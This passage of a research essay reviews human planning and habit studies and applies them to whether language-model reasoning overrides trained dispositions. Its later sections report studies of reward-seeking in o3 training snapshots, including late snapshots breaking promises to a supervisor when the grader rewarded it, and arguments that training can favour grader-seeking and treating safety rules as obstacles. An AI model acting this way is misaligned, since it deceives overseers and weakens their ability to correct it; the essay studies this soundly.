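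| Method | Permitted route | Forbidden door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 10 | −20 | obeys |
| One step ahead | 10 | 0 + 12 = 12 | goes through the door |
| One step ahead, with the aversion attached to being in the room | 10 | 12 − 20 = −8 | obeys |

In the second row, the aversion is no weaker, but it doesn't affect the plan because the formula replaces the cached value of the act with a prediction of the act's result. In the third row, the same aversion is to the result itself, so it carries over into the plan.

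*Models of morality*, a 2013 article, describes moral judgement in similar terms. Model-free learning assigns a bad value to pushing a person, because that has turned out badly before, and a good value to pushing a door. Someone relying on these values can therefore choose wrongly when a normally bad act would have a good result, or the reverse. Planning corrects such mistakes, and it can also override a rule that a person has learned only as a dislike of certain acts.

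Deeper planning may also override an aversion to the room. If being there is unpleasant in itself, the planner predicts the unpleasantness as a negative reward, which counts however far ahead they look. Anna's care for Ben worked like this, because his distress was painful for her even to imagine. But if the room merely has a low cached value, a planner who looks two steps ahead will ignore that value too and judge the room by what comes after it. An expected scolding may also fail to deter a planner, who will count it as a negative reward only if they think someone is watching.

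On this account, both sides of the earlier dispute describe something that can happen. Ruthenis's cases resemble the second row of the table, and the shard theorists' cases resemble the third. A learned value may or may not hold when a person plans, depending on what the value is attached to and on whether the person would experience the forbidden result as bad or has only stored a low number for it.

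Planning can also change the habit itself. In an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto, which Kool and colleagues describe, participants learned that one of two opening choices, A, was better than the other, B. Later, in a separate lesson, they learned that the situation A led to was worse than the one B led to. They never experienced the two lessons together, but they shifted towards B when they faced the opening choice again. A short rest before that choice increased the shift. A distracting task reduced the shift when it came during the second lesson but not when it came during the final choice, which suggests that the stored preference had changed before participants had to choose. The researchers propose that people imagine sequences of events, and that the imagined results train cached values much as real ones do.

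In the door example, this would gradually remove the aversion. With a learning rate of 0.1, each imagined visit that ends happily in the room moves the door's cached value a tenth of the way towards 12. The first visit raises it from −20 to −16.8. After 27 visits it is slightly above 10, and the person would go through the door out of habit. Someone who imagined being caught each time would strengthen the aversion instead.

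### Habits that choose the goal

People need a goal before they can plan. Kool and colleagues point out that comparing every possible goal would take far too long, so people may choose goals by cached value and plan only how to reach them. An experienced journalist, for example, knows from habit that interviews are worth getting, but has to plan how to get each one, because reaching a president is quite different from reaching a political dissident.

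Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, tested this with a version of the two-step task. In one experiment, participants chose between two of four actions on each trial. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen and the other two to a red one, so anyone who chose 1 or 3 was presumably aiming for blue. Occasionally, any of the four led to a green screen instead. Suppose someone chooses action 1, lands on green and wins. A planner learns something about green but nothing about blue. A simple habit would make the person more likely to choose action 1 again, but would not affect action 3.

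In fact, the win made people more likely to choose action 3 as well. They had apparently learned from the reward to aim for blue, although blue had played no part in producing it, and then planned how to get there. Cushman and Morris found this effect in several experiments. So people can plan flexibly for a goal that past reward has made habitual, even when the reward had nothing to do with that goal.

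A habit of this kind could keep an agent to its instructions. Someone whose habitual goal is to do what the client asked will use their ingenuity to get around obstacles to doing it. But the employee who splits a purchase order to stay under the approval limit may also be following a habitual goal, which is to get orders through. This person plans around one habit, respecting the limit, to satisfy another. To predict which habit will prevail, one has to know which one sets the goal, as well as how strong each is.

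*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports that people kept acting on such goals after they no longer applied. The evidence was clear for goals of avoiding punishment and weaker for goals of seeking reward, and people planned more when pursuing reward. Avoiding punishment may therefore be a harder goal to drop than gaining a reward, although the study used a laboratory game and did not test moral commitments.

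It is still unclear how often people choose goals this way. Keramati and colleagues point out that habitual goals can't explain their results. Someone who aimed for the screen they had aimed for before a win would repeat their first choice every time, and the participants did not. Kool and colleagues leave open whether people use all these combinations of habit and planning at once or switch between them to suit the task.

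### Losses that end a line of thought

People can't examine every way of reaching a goal. Eight choices between two options already give 256 possible sequences. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) investigated how people leave some of these out, which researchers call pruning. Forty-six volunteers learned to move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost a fixed amount, and in each round they had to earn as much as they could in a set number of moves, from two to eight.

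The largest gain was 140 pence. The largest loss was 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. In the first two groups, the best sequence sometimes went through a large loss to reach a larger gain. Participants often missed these sequences, and the pattern of their choices suggested that they had stopped thinking ahead when they came to the loss. Huys and colleagues modelled this with a probability p of stopping after each move:

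value of a move = immediate gain or loss + (1 − p) × value of the best continuation

Suppose a loss of 70 leads to a gain of 140. Someone who always looks past the loss correctly values the sequence at 70. If p, the probability that the person stops looking ahead after a large loss, is 0.6 (an illustrative figure), the person values the sequence at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 and looks for another sequence.

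The estimated p was higher after large losses than after other moves for 40 of the 46 participants. People disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, but this didn't account for the pruning. In the group with losses of 140, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the loss, so pruning saved effort without reducing earnings. Pruning did reduce earnings in the other two groups, yet the researchers found no difference in how much people pruned. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex and not a strategy people adjust to the task.

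This is the clearest laboratory evidence that a learned or innate reaction can steer planning while it is under way. Ruthenis thinks this is one of the ways heuristics direct a search. The effect would strengthen the aversion in the door example. If going through the door is painful in itself, the person may stop planning at that step and never consider the room. Similarly, someone who finds the first step of a betrayal horrible might never work out what they could gain from it.

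But pruning tends to rule out plans that begin with a large loss, and the honest plan can be one of them. Admitting a mistake at work is unpleasant at once but often turns out better later, whereas hiding it may do no harm until much later. A person who stops thinking at the first large loss will tend to overlook the advantages of admitting the mistake. Pruning therefore helps people keep a rule only when breaking it feels worse at the start than keeping it.

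A second reflex appeared when participants had only one move left. One box usually led on to the large gain, so people had learned to like it. On the last move, they could no longer reach that gain, and moving to the box lost 20 pence while the alternative gained 20. Participants still chose the box about 40 percent of the time. Their learned liking for it thus affected their choices even though they knew the layout and could plan.

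Huys and colleagues also tested whether people used learned values in place of the branches they had cut off, as the formula from Keramati and colleagues would suggest. Adding these values did not improve their model, although such values were essential in the three-stage task. The two tasks differ in many ways, so this result doesn't refute either account. Habit may complete an unfinished plan in some settings but not in others.

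### Options that seem impossible

Pruning can only affect options someone is already considering. A hungry person who notices a chocolate bar on a colleague's desk could take it while the colleague is out, but this may never seem like an option. Phillips and Cushman (2017) report three studies of this effect in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*.

The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) describes an experiment in which people read about someone with a problem and judged whether various solutions were possible. Some solutions were immoral, such as mugging someone, and some were physically impossible, such as turning a hat into a chocolate bar. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others had to wait at least that long. Those who waited called about a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, compared with as many as half for those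 who hurried. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* gives somewhat lower figures, reporting that people called almost 40 percent of immoral and irrational acts impossible when hurried but rarely did so after reflection. Ordinary acts seemed possible at either speed. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the study and found the same effect.

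Cushman suggested that the effect helps people behave well, because an act that seems possible "might start to feel pretty tempting". The experiment can't confirm this, because participants only judged what someone else could do. Some may also have taken "impossible" to mean "out of the question". The effect is also a weak safeguard, because hurried participants still called at least half of the immoral acts possible, and a short wait removed much of the difference. If people keep rules partly because breaking them doesn't cross their minds, thinking longer may weaken that protection.

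Outside an experiment, however, nobody gives people a list of solutions, so they have to think of an option before they can judge it. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research from several fields and found that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, attribute this to cached values, which bring to mind a few promising actions that people then compare by planning. Actions with high cached values keep coming to mind even when they are plainly wrong for the task. This gives some support to Quintin Pope's view that values influence which plans people think of, although a cached value is only a general sense of what usually works, which is much less than a moral value.

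Experiments with rats also separate selecting an action from deciding to carry it out. In work that Balleine and Dezfouli review, rats always performed one action for one food, then a second action for another food. After the rats had stopped performing both actions, the experimenters gave them some of the first food for free. The rats resumed the second action, which had followed that food in training, even when they no longer wanted the food. In a related experiment, rats that no longer wanted the food an action earned still selected that action, but performed it less vigorously. A learned association led the rats to select the action, and the current value of its result influenced how hard they worked at it.

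If people work in a similar way, a habit of obeying rules could be effective without ever overriding a plan to break them, because such a plan would rarely come to mind. This protection would be hard to notice and could easily be lost. An employee who has never thought of splitting an order will find the idea ordinary once a colleague mentions it. After that, only its predicted results and the employee's feelings about them count against it.

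### Doubts about the tasks

Much of this evidence depends on the two-step task and tasks derived from it, and researchers disagree about what they measure. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues describe two objections in their 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*. Some researchers argue that a sophisticated form of model-free learning could produce what looks like planning. Others, including Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), argue that people who seem to act from habit may be planning with mistaken beliefs about the task. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a winning key is lucky may press it again because they expect it to win, and an observer would mistake this for habit.

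Balleine and Dezfouli share some of these doubts. They note that it is hard to tell what participants have learned about the screens and their probabilities, or how many situations participants think there are. Rats in the older experiments learned what their actions did by trying them, whereas people in these tasks rely partly on the experimenter's instructions.

This dispute matters for the argument from human planning because, if apparent habits are often plans based on false beliefs, people plan more than the standard results suggest, and a good explanation could change their behaviour at once. The formula from Keramati and colleagues and the evidence for habitual goals would then need re-examining, since both come from variants of this task. The devaluation experiments and the research on pruning use other methods, so this objection doesn't affect them directly. However, none of the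 planning tasks requires people to break a rule they care about. The tasks show how stored values for money enter a plan, but moral aversions may enter differently.

Kuperwajs and colleagues also consider most planning experiments too simple. Participants learn an unfamiliar game quickly, have little reason to care about it and make only a few choices. Some researchers have therefore turned to harder games, such as a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. The model that best describes how people play it scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as three pieces in a line. It then searches ahead from the most promising moves, discards moves that score badly, and occasionally misses a feature. Experts look further ahead than beginners and miss fewer features.

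In this model, as in the formula with k steps, a quick evaluation takes over where the search stops. The review describes a similar arrangement in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo used trained neural networks to suggest moves, searched ahead from those moves, and used trained networks again to judge the positions it reached. So even a very strong planner can depend on learned responses for which options it considers and how good they look, though in AlphaGo those responses served the single aim of winning. It is less clear how people combine search with learned responses in chess. In millions of online games, players thought longer about positions where a deeper search would improve their move, and stronger players did this more, but there is still no detailed account of how they plan.

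The review also covers research suggesting that people simplify a problem before they start planning, keeping only the detail they need to solve it. This usually saves effort with little downside, but the simplified picture may leave out what an aversion would respond to. Anna, for example, might have thought only about property and never about Ben.

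## What training fixes when language models reason

AlphaGo's designers wrote its search program and used trained networks to guide it. A language model has no separate search program, and its reasoning comes from the same weights as its heuristics, so training shapes both the reasoning and the responses that reasoning might override. The argument from human planning applies to language models only if their reasoning changes what they do. If it does, how likely it is to override a trained habit of accepting correction depends on the goal of the reasoning.

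### Thoughts as actions

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) worked out when training by reward will produce thinking, even though a thought itself earns no reward. Their agent faces an outside situation *s* and has an internal thought state τ. At each step it either acts on the world, which may earn reward, or takes a thought action, which changes only τ. In a language model, τ is the reasoning written so far, a thought action adds a token to it, and an outside action adds a token to the answer.

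Thinking delays reward, and each step of delay multiplies the value of later rewards by the discount factor γ. An agent that improves its behaviour round by round will therefore start thinking in situation *s* only if

γ × V(s, τ′) > Q(s, τ, a) for every outside action a

τ′ is the thought state that the thought leads to, and V(s, τ′) is the reward the agent can expect if it then behaves as it already would in that state. Q(s, τ, a) is the value of acting at once. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best immediate act is worth 5. If a thought would lead to a response worth 8, thinking is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is more than 5, so reward will reinforce it. If the response is worth only 5.5, thinking is worth 4.95, and the agent will act without thinking.

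The starting policy must therefore already contain a better response for the thought to bring out. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and a reward at the right-hand end. At first, the agent walks away from the reward in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch to the second state before walking. After four rounds it skips the switch when it is near the reward, and after ten it walks right from anywhere without thinking. An ideal policy would never think, because it would already have the right response in every state. People also move from planning to habit with practice, and in this example reward alone produces the same progression.

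A second simulation is closer to a language model. Hanna and Corrado trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an agent that wandered around a five-by-five grid, outputting "A" before heading for the lower right corner and "B" before heading for the upper left. Next, they rewarded the network only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. It learned this much faster when it could still output the letters, and networks without the earlier training never learned it. The successful network output A, walked to the lower right corner, output B and walked to the upper left. The letters had no effect on the grid, but each one triggered a skill the network already had.

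Outputting a letter is thus a learned response that organizes other learned responses, which is roughly what Leibo and colleagues think deliberation is in people. This is not yet planning, because the network predicted nothing and found the right order by trial and error. But a useful thought can also be a prediction. Hanna and Corrado cite Bush and colleagues, who looked inside a network that others had trained by model-free methods and found that it had learned to propose and evaluate sequences of future actions. Model-free training can therefore produce a system that makes model-based choices, so deliberation can be a trained response and still work as planning.

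The same condition suggests how reward could undermine a trained disposition, although Hanna and Corrado do not discuss this. A model learns many ways of responding from human text, some more obedient than others. If a line of thought moves the model from an obedient response to a less obedient one that gets more reward, training will tend to reinforce that line of thought. The obedient response could remain in the weights, but the model would have learned to reason its way to the less obedient one.

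### Whether a refusal waits for the reasoning

Intermediate text can greatly affect a model's answer. Hanna and Corrado asked eleven language models to add five four-digit numbers. When the models had to answer immediately, none got more than about 7 percent of the sums right. When the researchers wrote the running totals into the prompt, accuracy rose to between 28.5 and 96 percent. The test doesn't show that the models would have written correct totals themselves.

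Written reasoning seems to have much less effect on whether a model refuses a request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora gave thousands of harmful and harmless requests to four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Four other models judged whether each final response was a refusal. The researchers then tried to predict the outcome from the reasoning model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. They used a probe, which is a weighted sum of that activity, and tested it on requests they had not used to fit it.

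The probe had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a random request that the model went on to refuse than to a random one that it went on to answer. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. When the probe was used to predict either refusal or answer, it was right 76 to 88 percent of the time, with the two outcomes counting equally. The first word of the reasoning predicted almost nothing, so the probe was not just picking up a telltale opening.

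An early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning is unnecessary. A teacher may know which pupils will solve a problem before they start, but the pupils still have to work it out. Ri and colleagues therefore ran further tests.

In one, they cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight final responses from each. They measured disagreement among the eight as

4 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. This is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. With only the first fifth of the reasoning in place, the average was already below 0.2, which is about what a split of 95 to 5 would give. Later reasoning rarely changed the outcome, though the model might still have made up its mind during that first fifth.

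Next, they compared each model's responses with thinking turned on and off, taking the majority verdict from 32 responses in each mode. The verdict stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where verdicts changed, three models became more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. The models' judgment did not improve overall.

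They also looked for places where the text swung from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse. Only 15 to 34 percent of the reasoning texts contained such a swing, and 71 to 92 percent of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the final response. About three-quarters came after the outcome was practically certain. When a swing did affect the response, the effect was nearly always in the direction the text suggested. Reasoning can reverse a model's initial leaning, but it seldom did in these models.

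Existing safety methods did not give the reasoning more influence either. Ri and colleagues tried nine of them, including inserting reminders into the reasoning and training on examples of careful safety analysis. Most reduced one kind of error but increased the other. One training method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 87 to 31 percent, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6 to 45 percent. These results should temper Herd's hope that developers can use deliberation to keep agents following their instructions, although his main proposal relies on a fresh copy of the model to review the plan.

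The results have two limits. The models are small by current standards, and larger ones may make more use of their reasoning. The models also only had to choose between refusing and answering, which a trained disposition can settle at once, much as habit settles whether to stop at a red light. The argument from human planning concerns the search for a means to an end, and a model can hardly have a complicated plan ready at the first token. Ri and colleagues cite work on reasoning tasks in which early activity predicted the answers to easy questions well but those to harder ones much less well. A model may decide immediately to take on a job and discover only many steps later that a restriction blocks it.

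### What remains when thinking is off

Comparing a model with thinking on and off is informative only if turning thinking off stops the reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, an October study of six models, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that it often does not. They checked whether the text before the final answer contained an explicit inference step, such as a calculation or a comparison of options. The table gives the share of responses with such a step.

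| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, with an instruction not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% |

With thinking off, how often Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly depended on the form of answer required, even when the underlying problem stayed the same. It did so in 37 percent of cases when it had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87 percent when it chose from a list, and 90 percent when it had to produce the answer itself.

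Telling models not to reason lowered their accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 percentage points. In another test, the researchers started the model's response with "The answer is", so that it had to answer before reasoning. Average accuracy across four models fell from 84 to 33 percent on open-ended questions, but only from 84 to 75 percent on yes-or-no questions. When models have to construct an answer, then, much of their accuracy depends on the written steps.

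An experimenter who turns thinking off and sees no change in behaviour could therefore wrongly conclude that reasoning makes no difference, when the model may have kept reasoning in its answer. This is probably a minor problem for the refusal study, because refusing is close to a yes-or-no choice, where the switch works best, and the probe doesn't depend on the switch. It would be a serious problem for a similar comparison of how models plan, because planning is open-ended.

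Turning thinking off doesn't shut down a separate planning system either. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced how attention heads, which carry information between tokens, contribute to solving problems. In models with a thinking switch, they found no heads that served only the thinking mode. With thinking off, these models used a broader set of heads, which compensated less efficiently for the missing reasoning. This agrees with the shard theorist who told Ruthenis that a language model contains no separate planner.

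Park and colleagues also tracked the heads during training. When small models learned from worked examples, they gained many new active heads and kept most of them. Under reward-driven training, relatively few heads became active, and these changed as the reward fluctuated. Park and colleagues infer that reward-driven training mainly helps a model make better use of abilities it already has, which fits Hanna and Corrado's condition on the starting policy. Researchers still dispute whether such training can also create new abilities.

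### Whose preferences the reasoning serves

A model that writes good code may be trying to help the user or to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores its work during training. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both motives produce the same code, just as a driver takes the same road on an ordinary morning whether by habit or by planning. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a way to tell the motives apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, a model that earns high reward without considering the grader is not a reward-seeker.

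The researchers changed those beliefs and observed whether behaviour followed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, never how an AI responded to them, so the copies could not simply imitate what they had read. The basic measure was

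gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over those of users. The documents had to put these preferences in conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's might infer that users shared them. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each time which party the model had been trained to please.

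They then applied it to snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that developed its abilities without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set other parties against each other, so the models had become more sensitive to the grader in particular.

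In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise after learning what the grader rewards, when OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

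The snapshot from late in training could keep its promise, and usually did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If a model accepted correction for the same kind of reason, developers would see reliable cooperation in training, but it would last only as long as the model believed cooperation was rewarded.

The late snapshot often explained this choice in its chain of thought, but written reasoning is an incomplete record of a model's aims. In the researchers' tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 snapshots reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about the grader.

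These snapshots had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The rise was uneven across tests, and the documents may have had side effects. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting. For example, a model may reason about graders when it writes code but rely on other heuristics in ordinary conversation.

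The late snapshot's behaviour resembles habitual goal selection in people, where past reward fixes the goal and planning finds the means. The snapshot changed its behaviour to fit its new beliefs, while apparently still aiming to satisfy the grader. To find out whether that aim is a habit, researchers would need a devaluation test, which would make the grader's approval worthless to the model and check whether the model still pursued it. If it did, its goal would be habitual in the same sense as the rat's lever-pressing.

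### Why training might favour such an aim

In the human experiment, people came to aim for a coloured screen because a reward had happened to follow it. Training can teach a model to aim for the grader's approval more systematically, because approval earns reward in every task. If a model trains equally on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that suits only one of them gains strength in a hundredth of the training, while the strategy of working out what the grader will approve can gain strength in all of it.

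*Physics of RL*, an online essay from March 2026, develops this idea in a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking thoughts that start out very rare can still come to dominate if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in their starting frequency raises the variety required by a roughly constant factor. One commenter pointed out that the result depends on lessons from one task carrying over to others. The commenter added that thinking about reward may also help an AI model find effective strategies, so it could improve faster than other ways of thinking.

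Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) puts such arguments in measurable terms. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and argue that developers have to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits to address the root cause.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers tried to predict such changes in their own training. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning gave some indication of its frequency afterwards, but it could change dramatically. They predicted the outcome better when they also considered the behaviour's selective advantage, meaning how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. A disposition to accept correction could therefore be common at the start and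 still become rare if other behaviour consistently earned more. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that if breaking safety rules earns more reward even after penalties, training can teach a model to treat the rules as obstacles.

Developers can influence both quantities. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, another online essay, points out that reward can act only on motives that a model tries out during training. If a model nearly always starts from the motive of helping its user, and this earns high reward, a competing motive may have little chance to gain strength. This resembles the human tendency not to think of immoral options, and it could fail in the same way once the model tries the competing motive.

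Developers can also change what they reward. In a discussion of that essay, one participant argued that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them, which is close to Byrnes's view. Another replied that a reward can also depend on the means, for example by crediting a good result only when principled reasoning led to it. The refusal study suggests a difficulty with this, since a model's written reasons may have little to do with its decision, and a grader that scores those reasons could reward reasoning that only appears principled.

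Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that it may exploit a flawed grader. The model can then earn the reward while following instructions, so a model with an aligned motive can earn nearly as much reward as a reward-seeking one. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy, because models trained this way can still carry unwanted behaviour into new situations.

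## Whether deliberation weakens rule-keeping

Ruthenis and Soares expect reasoning to lead an AI away from its trained dispositions, while Herd hopes developers can use reasoning to keep agents following their instructions. Researchers can test a small version of this disagreement by varying how much people or models think before a choice and measuring whether more thought makes them more or less cooperative and honest. Experimenters usually hurry some human participants and make others wait. For language models, they compare immediate answers with those the model gives after writing out its reasoning.

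### Quick decisions and generosity

In an influential set of experiments published in 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak had groups of four strangers play a public goods game. Each player received some money and decided how much of it to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplied the contributions and divided the total equally among the four. The group earned most if everybody gave everything, but each player earned most by giving nothing. People who had to decide quickly gave more than people who had to wait.

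Rand and his colleagues explain this with the social heuristics hypothesis. Most people deal mainly with relatives, friends and colleagues whom they will meet again, so cooperating usually benefits them and they learn to do it by habit. In a single game with strangers, someone who stops to think can work out that giving doesn't benefit them. This would be a human case of what Ruthenis describes, where deliberation leads someone to set aside a habit whose usual purpose doesn't apply.

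The effect did not replicate well. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new runs of one of the original experiments, all using methods fixed in advance. The table shows how much more the hurried participants contributed than the delayed ones, in percentage points.

| Participants counted | Original experiment | 21 replications |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.31 | 10.37 |

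The rows differ so much because 65.9 percent of the hurried participants missed their deadline, while only 7.5 percent of the delayed ones answered too early. Excluding the people who missed the deadline can make time pressure appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the deadline changes nobody's behaviour, and people contribute 50 percent of their money on average in both groups. If the fastest third of the hurried group happen to be more generous and give 60 percent, an analyst who keeps only them from that group will find a ten-point effect. The replicators concluded that their results fit this kind of selection and no effect of time pressure.

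Counting everyone can also make a real effect look smaller than it is, because a deadline that most people miss has not hurried them as much as the experimenter intended. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, describe the dispute over which analysis to trust and report that improved tests supported the social heuristics hypothesis.

Even where researchers find the effect, it depends on the people and the game. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found it when they described the game as a competition but not when they used the standard cooperative description. In *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, time pressure raised contributions only among participants who were new to such games and generally trusted other people. It made no difference when the experimenters changed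 the payoffs so that contributing also earned the individual most. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies in which deliberation reduced cooperation that cost the person something but not strategic cooperation.

So if thinking has an effect here, it seems to move people towards the choice that pays them more, whether or not that choice is cooperative. The title of the 2012 paper, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, suggests a broader effect. Reflection could still weaken an AI's trained cooperation if it conflicted with the AI's goals, but would be unlikely to do so if cooperating also served those goals.

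### Time pressure and lying

Keeping money in a public goods game breaks no rule, so experiments on lying are more relevant to the dispute about AI. Capraro (2016), in *Does the truth come naturally?*, told 1,013 Americans that the computer would assign each of them to Group 1 or Group 2 and then ask them to report their group. An honest report earned the participant and a stranger 10 cents each. A false report earned the participant 20 cents and the stranger 9. Half the participants had to answer within five seconds, and the other half had to think for at least thirty.

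In Capraro's study, participants saw their group number only on the screen where they had to report it. They knew beforehand that a lie would pay, but not which number was the lie. The deadline therefore limited their chance to work that out, as the social heuristics hypothesis requires. In two earlier studies of time pressure, people knew the most profitable answer before the clock started. In one of them, they reported a private die roll, and a six paid most.

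Of the hurried participants, 56.7 percent told the truth, compared with 44.2 percent of those who waited. Confused people choosing at random would have told the truth about half the time, and the hurried group told it significantly more often than that. Another possible explanation is that hurried people simply type whatever number is in front of them.

Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, tested that explanation with 1,389 participants. They showed some people their own group number and others the number of the stranger's group, so copying the number on the screen was honest in one version and a lie in the other. They also kept the two people's total payoff at 20 cents whether or not the participant lied, with 15 cents going to a liar. In the first study, a lie had raised the total from 20 cents to 29, so a participant could have lied to increase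 it. The table shows the share of participants who told the truth.

| Number on the screen | Hurried | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | 65.5% | 56.8% |
| Stranger's group | 72.5% | 69.7% |

If hurried people had only been copying, honesty would have fallen under time pressure in the second row. It rose slightly instead, but that rise could easily be chance, so time pressure clearly increased honesty in only one version of the game. Capraro and colleagues suggest that people who see the stranger's number need an extra step to find the profitable lie, or that the number reminds them of the person they would be cheating. The deadline was also weak, as hurried participants took about ten seconds on average and only 8.4 percent met it. The analysis included everyone, so the result does not come from dropping slow participants.

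In *Deception Under Time Pressure*, Konrad, Lohse and Simon (2017) distinguished deciding to lie for gain from noticing the opportunity, which must come first. Their laboratory experiment varied how long people had to reflect and examined whether they became aware that they could misreport. More time had no effect on the conscious decision whether to misreport.

This fits the finding by Phillips and Cushman that hurried people often don't see immoral solutions as possible. More thought may not weaken their wish to be honest, but it may make them aware of temptations. This distinction offers limited reassurance about AI, because a model that reasons at length about a task will tend to find opportunities to be dishonest.

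### Whether lying hurts a particular person

Contrary to Capraro's result, other experiments had found that tired or hurried people lied more. Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, tried to explain the conflict by pooling 73 experiments with 12,711 participants. In each, people could gain by lying, and researchers pushed some of them to rely on intuition. Fourteen experiments used time pressure, thirty used tiring tasks or deprived people of something such as sleep, and the rest used methods such as making people remember a string of digits.

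Köbis and colleagues grouped the experiments by who lost when a participant lied. In 57 the victim was abstract, such as the researchers' budget, and in 16 it was a particular person, such as another participant. When the victim was abstract, relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46 percent. If a quarter of people lie under ordinary conditions, that increase would bring the share to about 33 percent. When the victim was a particular person, intuition made no significant difference. Köbis and colleagues suggest that two quick impulses may cancel out in that case, one towards selfish gain and one against hurting somebody.

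They also looked separately at the seven experiments with the most precise results. In these, intuition increased lying when the victim was abstract and reduced it when the victim was concrete. But all four of the concrete-victim experiments in that group come from Capraro's two papers, so the finding that intuition reduced lying depends on a single type of game. Across all 73 experiments, the difference between the two kinds of victim narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

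Newer experiments don't fit the pattern well. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had people report private die rolls for money while remembering strings of letters. Nobody could catch them lying, and no other participant stood to lose. Under those conditions, the meta-analysis would predict more lying when the strings were long, but people lied less in two of the three experiments.

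Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, tested the account of Köbis and colleagues directly in a preregistered experiment. They had 764 people in China roll a virtual die three times on their phones and report the first roll, earning one yuan per point reported. The program recorded the true roll and never let it be a six, so everyone could gain by lying. Half the participants had 13 seconds for the whole task, and the rest had no time limit. Within each half, some believed they were sharing seven yuan with another participant, who would get whatever they didn't take.

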